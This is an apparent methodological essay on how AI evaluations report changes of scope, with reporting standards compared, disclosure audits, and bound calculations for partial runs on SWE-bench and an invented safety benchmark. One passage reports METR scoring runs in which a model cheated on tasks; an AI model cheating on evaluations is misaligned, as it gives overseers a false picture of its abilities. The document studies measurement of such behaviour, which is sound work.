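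The first version of the paper also left out a registered test of whether the gaps fall into separate clusters. The researchers ran it for a later version and got p = 0.001, which seems to confirm that the clusters exist. They then found that 92% of the test statistic came from two values, which many papers shared because they had tested the same few models. The registered test was a poor choice for this kind of data, and running it as planned and reporting only the result would have misled readers.

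*Frontier Lag* has a public registration on OSF, which the researchers say they filed before posting the manuscript. Manuscripts are posted at the end of a study, so this doesn't establish that the plan came before the data. OSF records the registration date independently, but readers would also need to know when the extraction began.

In the sixty-society experiment, the researchers saw results before all the runs had finished, which the plan had forbidden. Without that rule, readers would have seen this as ordinary practice rather than a deviation.

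### Reports without a public plan

Many evaluations have no registered plan, but their reports can still show a change or choice of scope, such as OpenAI's omission of 23 problems from SWE-bench Verified.

In June 2026, METR instead gave three time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored runs in which the model had cheated. The scoring rule can change the result. Suppose a model solves 50 of 100 tasks honestly, passes 20 by cheating and fails 30. Its success rate is 50% if cheating counts as failure and 70% if it counts as success. If the evaluators leave out the 20 tasks with cheating, the rate is 50 out of 80, or 62.5%.

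Counting cheating as failure measures what the model achieved by legitimate means. Leaving out the runs in which it cheated assumes that, without cheating, it would have done as well on them as on the others, which may be wrong if it cheats mainly when a task is too hard. METR published the results under all three rules, so readers can choose the one that fits their question.

In September 2026, ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI reasoning benchmarks, reported two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, each from a different harness. Reporting both makes readers less likely to mistake the effect of the harness for an ability of the model.

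Reporting several results is often more useful than defending a single one, but readers see only the results that the evaluators chose to show. This isn't a reason to suspect METR or ARC Prize, but readers could rule out selective reporting only if they had a dated list of the scoring rules and harnesses the evaluators intended to use.

### What readers can reconstruct from a plan

The main run of *IatroBench* had 3,600 responses, but only 245 of them had structured scores. Because Gringras registered the study, readers can see that this was a cut of 93%. Without the registration, a careful reader would still see both numbers, but could easily assume that the design had always been for Gemini 3 Flash to score everything and Claude Opus to check a sample.

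| Change | What the results alone would show | What the plan adds |
|---|---|---|
| *IatroBench*: partial scoring | 245 main-run responses have structured scores | All 3,600 should have had them |
| *IatroBench*: physicians' check | Physicians agreed fairly well with Gemini 3 Flash | They were also supposed to check the structured scores |
| *IatroBench*: added test | The gap is significant across five models | The registered tests were for single models, and two of the five fell short |
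| Li and colleagues: dropped model | Two models tested | A third model should have been included |
| *Frontier Lag*: coders' agreement | A kappa of 0.681 | Anything below 0.80 should have stopped the study |
| OpenAI: missing problems | 477 problems, when the benchmark has 500 | Nothing more about this omission |

The last row is an exception because a public benchmark has a known size. No such standard exists for how many models a team should test, which checks it should run or how much agreement it should require, so a reader can detect a cut in those only by knowing what the team intended.

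A plan also protects a prediction from later adjustment. Before testing, Gringras ranked the models by how much safety training he believed each had received, and predicted that the gap between patients and doctors would grow with the ranking. It did not (a correlation of 0.10, p = 0.475). This failure is informative because he had fixed the ranking in advance. The ranking was a judgement based on public information, so he could otherwise have argued for a different order after seeing the results, and one of the 120 possible orders of the five models would have matched the structured scores perfectly.

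With only five models, the correlation had to exceed 0.90 to be significant, so the test could have missed even a strong relationship. *IatroBench* therefore reports that it can't rule one out.

Most of what readers know about these changes still comes from the researchers' own lists. The OSF registrations for *IatroBench* and *Frontier Lag* are available, so anyone can look for changes the lists missed, as Claesen and colleagues did for psychology. Li and colleagues have not released their plan, so nobody outside the team can yet do the same for their study.

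Even with a public plan, readers can't tell why a study's scope changed unless the researchers recorded the reason. They can see that Gringras stopped after 245 structured scores and that Li's team dropped Llama, but not whether money, time or the early results led to either decision.

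## What do reporting standards for AI evaluations ask for?

Reporting standards for AI evaluations ask for more detail about what evaluators ran than about what they planned to run. Evaluators can therefore follow most of the guidance without telling readers that the original plan was larger.

To judge a change of scope, a reader needs the plan, a description of the run, the differences between the two, the reasons for them, and the timing of each change relative to the first results. In medicine, two checklists together cover most of this, SPIRIT for protocols and CONSORT for completed trials. AI evaluation has no equivalent pair, but several groups have published standards that cover some of these items.

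### Three standards compared

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out 28 criteria for reporting benchmark tests of a model's chemical and biological capabilities. The criteria apply to model reports, which developers publish alongside new models and often call system cards. The team consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a broader checklist based on a review of 52 publications on AI evaluation. The team also built a public website that displays existing results and flags missing details.

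The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science wrote its best-practice document for third-party evaluators, who test models that other organisations built. The document covers automated tests and leaves tests of agents mostly to other guidance.

The table shows how each document handles the five points, with the relevant item or section.

| What a reader needs | STREAM | Evaluation Cards checklist | International Network |
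|---|---|---|---|
| The plan | Partly: whether the developer set score thresholds before the run, 1(ii), and pre-registered its interpretation, 6(ii) | Yes: a public protocol with hypotheses, methods and decision criteria ("Protocol & Pre-run") | Partly: evaluators design a protocol (C.1.1), but preregistration appears only in the glossary |
| What the evaluators ran | Yes: number of items, 2(i); model versions, 3(i); prompts and limits, 3(iii); number of runs, 4(ii) | Yes: settings, versions, logs, failures and retries ("Run Logging & Repro Capture") | Yes: full logs, model version, provider, code and settings (C.3) |
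| The differences | Partly: differences from the published test, 2(i) and 2(ii), and from a registered interpretation, footnote to 6(ii) | Yes: all deviations from the plan ("Run Logging & Repro Capture") | Partly: changes made while refining the test (C.1.1, C.1.2) |
| The reasons | Partly: for a changed method, 2(ii), and how the developer chose a subset of items, 2(i) | Yes: a justification for each deviation (same item) | Yes: for each of those changes (C.1.1) and for the final settings (C.1.2) |
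| Whether the evaluators had seen results | Partly: for score thresholds, 1(ii) | Not directly: a time stamp for each deviation (same item) | Not directly: the effect of each change on results (C.1.1) and a separate set of items for the final test (C.1.2) |

The last row has the weakest answers. A time stamp on a deviation helps only if readers also know when the evaluators first looked at results. For example, if evaluators dropped a model on 12 May, readers also need to know that the first scores arrived on 10 May.

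### STREAM compares the run with the published test

Developers often modify a benchmark before using it. For its o3 model, OpenAI made ProtocolQA, a multiple-choice test about laboratory protocols, open-ended so that it would be harder and more realistic. McCaslin and colleagues accept that such changes can improve a test, but point out that outsiders can't follow them without good documentation. Under item 2(ii), a developer that changes the scoring or method of someone else's test has to acknowledge the change and briefly justify it.

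Item 2(i) similarly scores the reporting of missing test items. A developer that reports only the number of items it used gets half a point. To get the full point, it must also give the size of the original test and explain how it chose the subset, for example at random.

Suppose the developer of one of the models in the invented safety benchmark applied these criteria to its own results. Its report would show that it ran 480 of the 600 prompts, how it chose them, and that it ran each one three times. Readers wouldn't learn that the plan was for five repetitions, because the published test doesn't specify the number. They also wouldn't learn that the evaluators dropped two models, because a model report covers only the developer's own model.

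STREAM comes closest to requiring a plan in item 6(ii). To meet this item, the developer must describe the evidence that would have changed its conclusion about the model's risk, and state whether it registered this interpretation beforehand, publicly or with a credible third party. A footnote adds that the developer should acknowledge any later change of interpretation. But a developer that says it registered nothing can still get full marks, so a perfect score doesn't show that a plan existed. This is consistent with STREAM's purpose, which is to grade the reporting rather than the evaluation.

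Several criteria apply only "where applicable", and McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders often won't be able to tell when a developer has ignored one of them, so the omission may not lower the developer's score. For example, if a developer changed how it scored a private test and didn't mention it, a grader would have no reason to deduct points.

STREAM lets a developer leave hazardous details out of the public report if it gives them to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and the report includes a statement from that party. The same arrangement could cover a confidential evaluation plan.

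### The Evaluation Cards website leaves out most of the planning items

The checklist by Reuel and colleagues covers planning most thoroughly. Under it, evaluators register a design before they build the test and a protocol before they run it. They also record the performance they expect and commit to a reporting plan that lists the outputs, subgroup results and comparisons they will publish. Readers can then see if the final report omits a promised comparison.

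After the run, evaluators list each deviation with its date and justification. A separate item covers constraints they met, such as a lack of money, time or access, and how these should affect the interpretation of the results. For the invented benchmark, the evaluators would therefore have to report that they ran out of money and explain how this affected their conclusions.

Reuel and colleagues don't present the checklist as finished. They are using it in a Delphi process, in which experts comment on proposals over several rounds until they reach consensus or identify where they disagree.

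The website covers much less of this. Reuel and colleagues included only items likely to appear in published documents, and left plans, pilot runs and changes during the run to registries and similar systems. They argue that evaluators would resist filling in fields with no published source, and that this burden has limited earlier documentation schemes. The argument is reasonable, but they left out the items that readers most need when an evaluation changes. The website does have a field for a link to a registration.

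The EvalEval Coalition is a group of more than 500 people working on AI evaluation. Its *A reporting layer for AI evaluations* explains that the coalition's website leaves a cell empty if a developer has not published a score, and treats the gap as information. However, an empty cell looks the same whether the developer never ran the test or ran it and withheld a bad result. Only a plan that named the test would help readers tell these cases apart.

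The EvalEval Coalition also asks developers to disclose setup details, including the reasoning budget, maximum output length, harness version, test set and number of attempts. These details cover most of an evaluation's scope, but only for the final version the developer ran.

### The International Network separates tuning from testing

The International Network expects evaluators to adjust prompts and settings as they learn how a model behaves. It also expects them to document what they changed, why, and how it affected the results, and to keep a record of the settings they discarded. These records are similar to the pilot history in Vaccaro's template, except that evaluators write them as they go.

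The document deals with the timing of changes by dividing the test items. As a starting point, evaluators set aside two to five items for a first look, use 70–80% of the items to refine the test, and keep the remaining 20–30% for the final result. They don't look at the final set until they have settled everything else. This lets them see many results while making changes, but not the ones they will report.

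This protection makes the final result less precise. Evaluators using the invented 600-prompt benchmark would report results on about 120 to 180 prompts. For a rate near 50%, the standard error would rise from 2.0 percentage points to between 3.7 and 4.6. The International Network describes the percentages as a rule of thumb and says that the absolute number of items usually matters more, so a large benchmark could use a smaller share for tuning.

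Readers can also mistake a planned split for a cut in scope. If a report gives results for 150 of 600 prompts, they can't tell whether the evaluators chose those 150 from the start or stopped early. The International Network tells evaluators who create their own splits to document them and explain how they allocated the items, but a record of the split dated before the run would show that it was planned.

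The document advises evaluators to check that early results fall within the expected range and to investigate large differences from the developer's published scores. These checks are a sensible way to catch a broken server or a badly formatted prompt, but if evaluators look for errors only when a score seems too low, they will fix the mistakes that lower scores and keep some that raise them. Publishing a record of every repair would let readers notice this pattern, although the document doesn't explicitly tell evaluators to do so.

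The International Network based its document on the initial public draft of AI 800-2, guidance that NIST published in January 2026. It took three principles for protocol design from the draft: results should be comparable, conditions should resemble real use as far as practical, and evaluators should weigh thoroughness against cost. Under the last principle, evaluators may choose a smaller test to save money. The International Network considers it an open question whether cheaper evaluations count as good practice, and doesn't settle which steps evaluators should prioritise when they can't afford them all.

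### Which standards are binding?

STREAM, the Evaluation Cards checklist, NIST's draft and the International Network's document are all voluntary. No regulator checks whether an evaluator has followed them. Reuel and colleagues deliberately give no grades or pass marks on their website, so the only penalty for an omission is that readers can see it.

Conferences can get researchers to fill in a voluntary checklist by asking for it with every paper. McCaslin and colleagues cite the reproducibility checklist that the NeurIPS conference introduced in 2019 as perhaps the most successful example in machine learning. Model reports don't pass through a conference or journal, so no editor can insist on a missing detail before publication.

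The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary but has more legal weight, because developers who sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission enforces for general-purpose models. Under the Code's safety chapter, developers of the most advanced models send the Commission's AI Office a model report on how they assessed and reduced the risks, including their evaluations.

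The International Network notes that Appendix 3 of that chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means that the result reflects what the evaluators were testing and not a fault in the setup, and external validity means that it holds outside the test. None of these is the same as keeping to a plan. If a developer drops 120 prompts and carefully documents the other 480, anyone with access can reproduce the result of the smaller test without learning that prompts were dropped.

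### How much do evaluators disclose in practice?

In the largest audit, Reuel and colleagues applied Evaluation Cards to 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. The abstract gives the number of results as 101,843, but the main text gives 101,955. Their software collected the results from leaderboards, evaluation tools and contributors, matched different names for the same model, and checked which fields had an entry.

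| What they checked | Finding |
|---|---|
| Settings needed to repeat a test | At least one missing for 96.5% of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and measure |
| Maximum length of output | Missing for 95.6% |
| Temperature | Missing for 93.9% |
| Limits on the run, for agent benchmarks | Missing for all |
| The same settings where both a developer and an outside evaluator had reported results (180 pairs of model and benchmark) | Developers filled in 0.0% of the fields on average, outside evaluators 16.6% |
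| Documentation of each benchmark | Median of 10.7% complete |
| Link to a registration | Filled in for no benchmark |

These figures describe the information in the database, which may be less than the evaluators published. If the temperature appears in a paper but not on the leaderboard, the software may record it as missing.

The median of 10.7% for benchmark documentation, equivalent to three of the website's 28 fields, may reflect missing records more than poor documentation by the benchmarks' makers. The website imports most of its benchmark descriptions from another database, which had matching records for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks.

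The count of zero registrations, which the Manifund page cited as evidence of low adoption, is also weaker evidence than it appears. The registration field's name suggests that it belongs to the website itself rather than to an imported database, so it may stay empty until somebody enters a link. The count shows only that the database had no links to registrations, and evaluations may have been registered without being linked there. *IatroBench* and *Frontier Lag* both have public registrations.

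The audit also found that readers can rarely check one report against another. Of 49,865 model-benchmark pairs, 98.2% had results from only one party. In 94 of 181 groups of results from several organisations on the same measure, the results differed by more than the website's 5% threshold. Some of these gaps could be due to chance, since the threshold doesn't account for random variation, but others may come from unreported differences in how the organisations ran the test.

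*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) examines research papers from 2024 to 2026. The researchers found 628 with five search queries they had registered before reading any of the papers. They sampled 320, and an AI model successfully coded 312, of which 227 compared systems using a judge's scores. The model had to quote the exact words that supported each answer or record that the paper didn't state one.

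In the full sample, 19.8% of the eligible papers reported replication and 45.8% reported uncertainty. Hand checks agreed with the AI model about 88% of the time. Even if all the disagreements were disclosures that the model had missed, about two-thirds of the papers would still not report replication. Papers omitted the number of test items less often, but 21 of the 60 that the researchers examined for a claimed improvement didn't state it. Readers of those papers couldn't check whether the evaluators had dropped items.

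The researchers also caution that a missing disclosure doesn't make a conclusion wrong. Evaluators may have repeated their runs and simply not mentioned it.

*What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) is a much smaller pilot. The audit scored each paper on a set of fields, giving a zero for missing information. Papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, and those on classical benchmarks, which have fixed questions, averaged 0.66. Part of the gap comes from a field for the harness, which applies only to agent benchmarks. Agent papers also scored lower on reporting costs. The audit speculates that this may be because a high cost makes a result look less impressive. The sample was only twelve papers, so the averages could easily change in a larger one.

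Every zero in the pilot came from an omission, and the audit found no false statements. The audit therefore recommends having the harness record the details automatically instead of relying on stricter peer review. This would probably fix many of the gaps in the other two audits, since the software already has the temperature, the output limit and the number of items. But it wouldn't automatically record that the evaluators had intended to test two more models, or why they changed their minds.

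### Is a full report afterwards enough?

The best argument for reporting standards that need no advance plan is that evaluators can apply them to tests they have already finished. They can still publish the settings, the number of attempts and the missing runs for last year's evaluation, though it is too late to pre-register it. These standards also suit exploratory work and tests that evaluators have to complete in a few days.

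Reporting can take little work. McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers for all their criteria and found that many needed only a few sentences. They argue that a clear template might save time for teams under commercial pressure, who would otherwise have to decide what to include.

A complete log can also reveal some of the problems that registration is meant to prevent. If evaluators tried ten prompts and reported the best score, a log of all ten would show this even if they had not registered a plan. But evaluators normally control the log, so they can publish accurate files for one prompt and leave out the other nine.

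PREP-Eval (Carro et al.) also argues for registration on the grounds that evaluators who write up their methods only afterwards can make doubtful choices look sound. They can do this without lying, because once they know the result, they can usually find a respectable reason for the decisions that led to it, and may well believe it.

Even a perfect log of an evaluation can't rule out that the developer chose a threshold after seeing the results. In one of the sample answers by McCaslin and colleagues, a fictional developer registers that a score below 60% would be strong evidence that a model lacks expert-level skill at laboratory troubleshooting. If the model scores 62%, this developer has to test further. A second developer with the same score but no registered threshold could decide afterwards that 65% was the right level and report that the model is below it. Both developers could publish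 identical logs containing every prompt, setting and answer.

Under STREAM, the second developer should disclose that it set the threshold after the run. An honest developer would, but readers would have no dated record to check the statement against. Registering the threshold with a third party before the run would provide that record with very little effort, even if the developer had no time to write a full protocol.

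Full reporting after an evaluation is most convincing as a substitute for a pre-registered plan when outsiders have already fixed almost everything. If a benchmark's public release sets the items, prompts, repetitions, scoring and threshold, and an evaluator runs it once on a named model, a separate plan would add little. Full reporting becomes less convincing as the evaluator makes more of these choices, and safety evaluators often choose their own models, graders and levels of concern.

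Evaluators who register a plan still need to report what they did. Most of the psychologists whose articles Claesen and colleagues examined didn't fully disclose their deviations from their public plans.

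## How should a change of scope be written up, and what can a partial run show?

Evaluators can write up a change of scope in a table that lists what they planned beside what they ran. The table should also give the reason for the change, its date, whether they had seen any results by then, and how it affects their claims. Psychologists have worked out most of this method. If the evaluators left out test items, they can also do a short calculation to show how far those items could have moved the score.

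### The psychologists' table

Psychologists have tended to report deviations from their preregistered plans in inconsistent places. In *Best Laid Plans*, Willroth and Atherton (2024) say they have reported their own in places including footnotes, separate online files and remarks scattered through the text. Many researchers report nothing. *Preregistration of Psychology Meta-Analyses* compared 100 preregistered meta-analyses (statistical summaries of existing studies) with their plans and found deviations in every one. The median number of deviations was nine, and the median number undisclosed was eight.

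Willroth and Atherton propose a standard table with one row for each deviation. Authors choose the type of change, the reason and the timing from fixed lists. They then copy the original wording from the plan, describe what they did instead, and explain how the change might affect a reader's interpretation. Copying the wording takes seconds and stops authors from paraphrasing the plan in a way that makes the change look smaller.

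They count any discrepancy between the plan and the final article as a deviation, so their table also covers changes that a trial team would call amendments. A single list is easier for readers to use, as long as it gives the timing of each change.

Their own work includes an example of a useful entry. The researchers had planned to divide participants' ages by ten so that the results would show change per decade, but didn't. In the entry, they explain that this affects only the units, not the direction or statistical significance of any result. Readers can check that reasoning, which they couldn't do if the researchers had written only "minor".

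In a second example, the researchers planned to sort places into three categories, from urban to rural, but did not specify whether they would treat these as steps on a scale or as separate groups. They first ran the analysis one way, then remembered that they had intended the other. Because they had already seen results, they published both versions, which agreed. Willroth and Atherton call such a gap in the plan an "unregistered step" and list it separately from the deviations.

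Their menu for timing has five stages:

- before data collection
- during collection
- after collection but before anyone has access to the data
- after access but before the planned analysis
- after the results of that analysis

An AI evaluation can pass through all five in an hour, and the harness may score each answer as it arrives. Evaluators should therefore record which scores they had seen, because a plain "yes" or "no" often leaves out too much.

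A long list of deviations may count against researchers less than they fear. Willroth and Atherton asked psychology editors how a deviation would affect their view of a paper, on a scale from 1 (very negatively) to 5 (very positively). The average was 3.3 if the authors had disclosed and explained the deviation, but 1.3 if it came to light only during peer review. The results include only 34 of the 170 editors contacted, and these editors preregistered 60% of their own research on average, so they may be unusually sympathetic.

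AI evaluators who publish without a journal can still deposit the table somewhere that records the date. For example, researchers fill in the Leibniz Institute for Psychology's *Deviation Template* online, export it as a PDF and submit it to an archive.

### When is a departure from the plan an improvement?

In *When and How to Deviate From a Preregistration*, Lakens (2024) judges a deviation by how it affects the severity of the test and the validity of the conclusion. His textbook chapter *Preregistration and Transparency* describes a severe test as one that is likely to prove a prediction wrong if it is wrong and right if it is right, and validity as the approximate truth of the conclusion.

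Suppose evaluators predict that a model will give unsafe answers to fewer than 5% of prompts. If they read the answers and then exclude the most troublesome prompts, the prediction can succeed even if it is false, so the test is less severe. If they instead discover that the grader has been labelling polite refusals as unsafe, correcting this makes the conclusion more likely to be true, even though they change the scoring after seeing results. Lakens accepts some loss of severity if researchers can argue convincingly that the planned analysis had low validity.

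He distinguishes five reasons for deviating. The table applies them to AI evaluation, with invented examples.

| Reason | Example | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Unforeseen event | A developer withdraws a model | None on the results for the other models |
| Error in the plan | The plan names the wrong answer key | Correcting it makes the conclusion more valid |
| Missing information | The plan has no rule for answers that refuse and then help anyway | Less severe if evaluators choose the rule after seeing scores |
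| An untested assumption fails | The analysis treats repeated answers as independent, but they are nearly identical | A corrected analysis is more severe, because it produces fewer false findings |
| A supporting hypothesis turns out to be false | The grader can't recognise dangerous computer code | Replacing the grader makes the conclusion more valid |

Willroth and Atherton offer a simpler rule. A deviation is probably justifiable if it is necessary or clearly improves the research. Otherwise, researchers should keep to the plan and report the alternative as an extra analysis.

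They cite switching from a two-sided to a one-sided test, which looks for a difference in only one direction, as an example of a change to avoid. Lakens's chapter explains that if researchers switch whenever the two-sided test narrowly fails, with a p-value between 0.05 and 0.10, their false-positive rate doubles from 5% to 10%.

That effect is easy to calculate because the switch follows a known rule. *Preregistration Does Not Improve the Transparent Evaluation of Severity in Popper's Philosophy of Science* (Rubin, 2024) objects that researchers who deviate to improve validity usually have no such rule. An error rate is how often a study would reach a wrong conclusion if it were repeated many times. If researchers may change the analysis whenever the data seem to call for it, the error rate can't be calculated, because nobody knows how often they would change it or what they would choose.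 Rubin concludes that a plan that allows this freedom is no more transparent about severity than no plan.

His argument is a strong objection to relying on the revised analysis alone, but it concerns changes prompted by the data, so it doesn't apply to evaluators who cut 120 prompts because of cost. Evaluators who also publish the registered analysis, as *IatroBench* does, give readers at least one result with a known error rate.

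Some choices made after seeing the data are also harmless. In *Preregistration has a socio-epistemological and a logical rationale* (2026), a post on her blog Error Statistics, the philosopher Deborah Mayo gives the example of searching a whole DNA database for a match to a criminal's DNA. Nobody named the suspect in advance, but a match is still strong evidence if false matches are extremely rare. Similarly, if evaluators notice a wrong answer in a mathematics benchmark's answer key, they can prove that it is wrong, whichever model benefits from the correction. They still need to look for errors that hurt the other models.

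### A disclosure table for the invented benchmark

Suppose the evaluators of the invented safety benchmark registered a plan on 1 May with no rule for what to do if the money ran out. They put the 600 prompts in random order and tested the models one after another. On 6 May, a bill showed that answers cost more than they had budgeted. They saw the first scores on 10 May, and the money ran out on 12 May.

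| Part of scope | Planned | Run | Reason | Date | Results seen? | Effect on the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test items | 600 prompts | The first 480 in the random order | Answers cost more than budgeted | 6 May | No | The rates still estimate the full set, with a wider margin |
| Repetitions | 5 per prompt | 3 per prompt | Answers cost more than budgeted | 6 May | No | Weaker evidence about failures that happen only occasionally |
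| Models | 8 | 6 | Money ran out before tests of the last two began | 12 May | Yes for four models, but not for the two dropped | No claim about the two dropped models; 15 of the 28 planned comparisons remain |
| Scoring (gap in the plan) | No rule for answers that refuse and then help anyway | Counted as unsafe | The grader labelled them inconsistently | 11 May | Yes for four models | Affects 12 of 8,640 answers; the report gives the rates both ways |
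| Settings and budgets | As registered | No change | | | | None |

The reason given for a cut should explain both why the evaluators had to cut something and why they cut these particular items. "Lack of money" would explain why the test is smaller, but not which prompts they cut. In this table, the random order explains which prompts they cut, and readers can check it if the evaluators published the order beforehand.

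The missing models need the most careful explanation. The evaluators dropped them after seeing how four others had scored, so readers may suspect them of protecting a favourite from two strong rivals, even without any results for those rivals. The evaluators can largely answer this suspicion by showing that they set the order of the models before the run.

In the last column, the evaluators should name the claim that changes. Readers learn very little from "limited impact". If the evaluators wrote in the draft that model A was the safest of eight, they should write in the final report that it had the lowest rate of unsafe answers among the six models tested. They should also correct the abstract, because many readers won't reach the table.

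### How far missing items can move a score

If evaluators planned N items, ran m of them and got k positive results, they can calculate the lowest and highest rates that the full set could have given. At one extreme, none of the missing items would have been positive. At the other, all of them would have been. The full rate therefore lies between:

k / N and (k + N − m) / N

A "positive" result can be a correct answer or a harmful one, as long as each item has only two possible outcomes. The gap between the limits is (N − m) / N, the share of items the evaluators left out, and it doesn't depend on the score. Leaving out 5% of the items, for example, puts the limits 5 percentage points apart.

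These limits require no assumptions about the missing items. However, they apply only to the planned set, and they don't account for variation between runs or errors in scoring.

### OpenAI's 477 of 500 tasks

In April 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-4.1 completed 54.6% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. According to *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API*, the score left out 23 of the 500 tasks because their solutions could not run on OpenAI's infrastructure. OpenAI named all 23 and reported a lower limit of 52.1%, which counts them all as failures. If GPT-4.1 had solved them all, its score would have been 56.7%.

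Solving 260 of the 477 tasks would give 54.5%, and solving 261 would give 54.7%, so the reported 54.6% is probably an average over several runs. The same limits apply to averages.

OpenAI's note about the missing tasks covers the other models in the same row of results, so the calculation also works for them.

| Model | Reported score on 477 tasks | All 23 missing tasks failed | All 23 missing tasks solved |
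|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 54.6% | 52.1% | 56.7% |
| o3-mini (high) | 49.3% | 47.0% | 51.6% |
| GPT-4o | 33.2% | 31.7% | 36.3% |

GPT-4.1 solved about 25 more tasks than o3-mini, and only 23 tasks were missing. Even if GPT-4.1 had failed all 23 and o3-mini had solved them all, GPT-4.1 would still have led by about half a point. The omission therefore can't explain GPT-4.1's lead, although luck in the individual runs might explain some of it.

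The reason for the omission is also reassuring, because a technical fault that affects every model in the same way gives a company little chance to remove the tasks that one model fails. OpenAI (2025) described the 477 tasks as a "fixed subset" when it released o3 and o4-mini the same month. The 23 omitted tasks may still differ from the rest, since seven come from one project, the plotting library Matplotlib.

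Other evaluators have left out different numbers of tasks. On its *SWE-bench Verified* page, Epoch AI says it excluded 16 tasks that didn't run reliably. Claude Sonnet 3.7's score was based on 489 tasks, and the scores of later Anthropic releases were based on all 500. Epoch AI expects its omission to have a negligible effect, which may well be right, but the 16 tasks could change a score by up to 3.2 percentage points.

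These differences matter when scores are close. If one developer reports 70% on all 500 tasks and another reports 72% on 477, the second model's full score could be anywhere from 68.7% to 73.3%, so the missing tasks could put it behind the first.

OpenAI has since dropped the benchmark. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), it described an audit of 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task. The audit found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the tasks (about 82). Some tests required a function name that the task description never mentioned.

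Those 82 tasks make up at least 16% of the benchmark, so they were a bigger problem than the 4.6% of tasks that OpenAI had left out. OpenAI also found that all the leading models it tested could reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions from memory, so a higher score no longer showed that a model was better at programming.

### 24 harmful answers on 480 prompts

In the invented benchmark, the evaluators ran 480 of the 600 prompts and counted one answer per prompt. One model gave 24 harmful answers. What readers can infer about all 600 prompts depends on how the evaluators chose the 120 they dropped.

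If readers know nothing about that choice, the number of harmful answers could be anything from 24 to 144, so the model's rate is between 4% and 24%. A developer could call 4% a success but might stop a release at 24%.

If the evaluators dropped the prompts at random, the best estimate is 24 out of 480, or 5%. The usual formula for a 95% margin, with a correction because the full set is limited to 600 prompts, is:

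1.96 × √( p(1 − p)/m × (N − m)/(N − 1) )

Here p is 0.05, m is 480 and N is 600, which gives a margin of about 0.9 percentage points. The margin is small because the evaluators already have answers to 480 of the 600 prompts. They would expect about six harmful answers among the other 120, and the number would probably be between one and eleven.

Readers may care less about these 600 prompts than about similar prompts that real users might write. If the benchmark's prompts are a random sample of those, the margin of error is about 1.9 points with 480 prompts, compared with 1.7 with all 600. Randomly dropping a fifth of the prompts therefore reduces precision very little.

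The truth often lies between these two cases. Suppose the evaluators dropped the 120 longest of 600 prompts, and the 120 longest prompts they did run produced 12 of the 24 harmful answers, a rate of 10% for those prompts. If the dropped prompts had the same rate, they would add 12 harmful answers, for a total of 36 out of 600, or 6%. If they had twice that rate, the total would be 8%. Neither figure is certain, but both are better estimates for the full set than the 5% measured on the 480 prompts that were run.

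Evaluators can also calculate how high the rate of harmful answers on the dropped prompts would have to be to change the decision. If the developer has promised not to release a model with a rate above 10%, the model can give up to 60 harmful answers across the full set. The dropped prompts would have to produce more than 36 to exceed that limit. That is a rate above 30%, six times the rate on the prompts the evaluators ran. Such a high rate may seem unlikely if the dropped prompts were only a little longer than the rest, but more plausible if they were the most aggressive in the set.

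Rankings are more fragile. Suppose a second model gives 48 harmful answers on the same 480 prompts, twice as many as the first. The difference is only 24 answers, so the 120 missing prompts could reverse the order. If readers don't know how the evaluators chose which prompts to drop, they can be sure of the ranking only if the difference is more than 120 answers.

### What zero successes can show

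The most reassuring result on a test of dangerous capability is that the model never succeeded, but how reassuring it is depends on the number of attempts. If the model's true success rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no success in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound, the highest rate still reasonably compatible with the result, which is close to 3/n for large n.

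| Attempts, all unsuccessful | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Chance of missing a true success rate of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 90% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 55% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 5% |

Evaluators who cut a test from 300 attempts to 60 can still truthfully report that the model never succeeded, but the result is compatible with a success rate nearly five times as high. That difference matters if an attacker can keep trying. Someone who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once if the success rate is 1%, and a chance of over 99% if it is 5%.

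The attempts also have to be independent. Suppose 300 attempts consist of five repetitions on each of 60 prompts. If a model always responds to a given prompt in the same way, the repetitions add no information, and the upper bound is about 5% instead of 1%. If the results for the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5, the 300 attempts are equivalent to 100 independent ones under a common approximation, and the bound is about 3%. This is one reason to reduce the number of repetitions before reducing the number of prompts.

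But repetitions are valuable if a prompt triggers a failure only occasionally. If it does so one time in ten, cutting repetitions from five to three lowers the chance of catching the failure from 41% to 27%.

The cuts to the invented benchmark reduce precision most in small categories. Suppose 20 of the 600 prompts concern chemical weapons. The plan provided for 100 attempts on them, and if none had produced an unsafe answer, the upper bound on the rate of unsafe answers would have been 3%. After the cuts, there might be 16 of these prompts with three repetitions each, or 48 attempts, and the same result would give a bound of 6%. Both figures assume independent attempts, so the real bounds could be higher. A report that gave only the overall rate would hide this loss of precision.

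Statisticians disagree about whether the reason for stopping matters. Some hold that the evidence depends only on the data, so 60 failures mean the same whether the evaluators planned 60 attempts or stopped early because they liked the result. Mayo replies in her post that researchers who can stop whenever they choose are more likely to reach a misleading conclusion. If evaluators record why they stopped, readers on either side can use the result.

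### A narrower claim, a new version or a fresh run

When the answers are sound and only the coverage has shrunk, it is enough to narrow the claim. The evaluators of the invented benchmark can report the rates for six models and withdraw any claim about the other two. If a model shows no failures in a category with 48 attempts, they should report the upper bound on its failure rate rather than say it "never" fails.

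If the benchmark's maintainers permanently remove 120 faulty prompts, the remaining 480 should become a new release with its own version number. But if evaluators skipped 120 prompts to save money, release 1.0 still has 600 prompts, and the evaluators have only a partial result on it. Calling this a complete run of "release 2.0" would hide the missing prompts.

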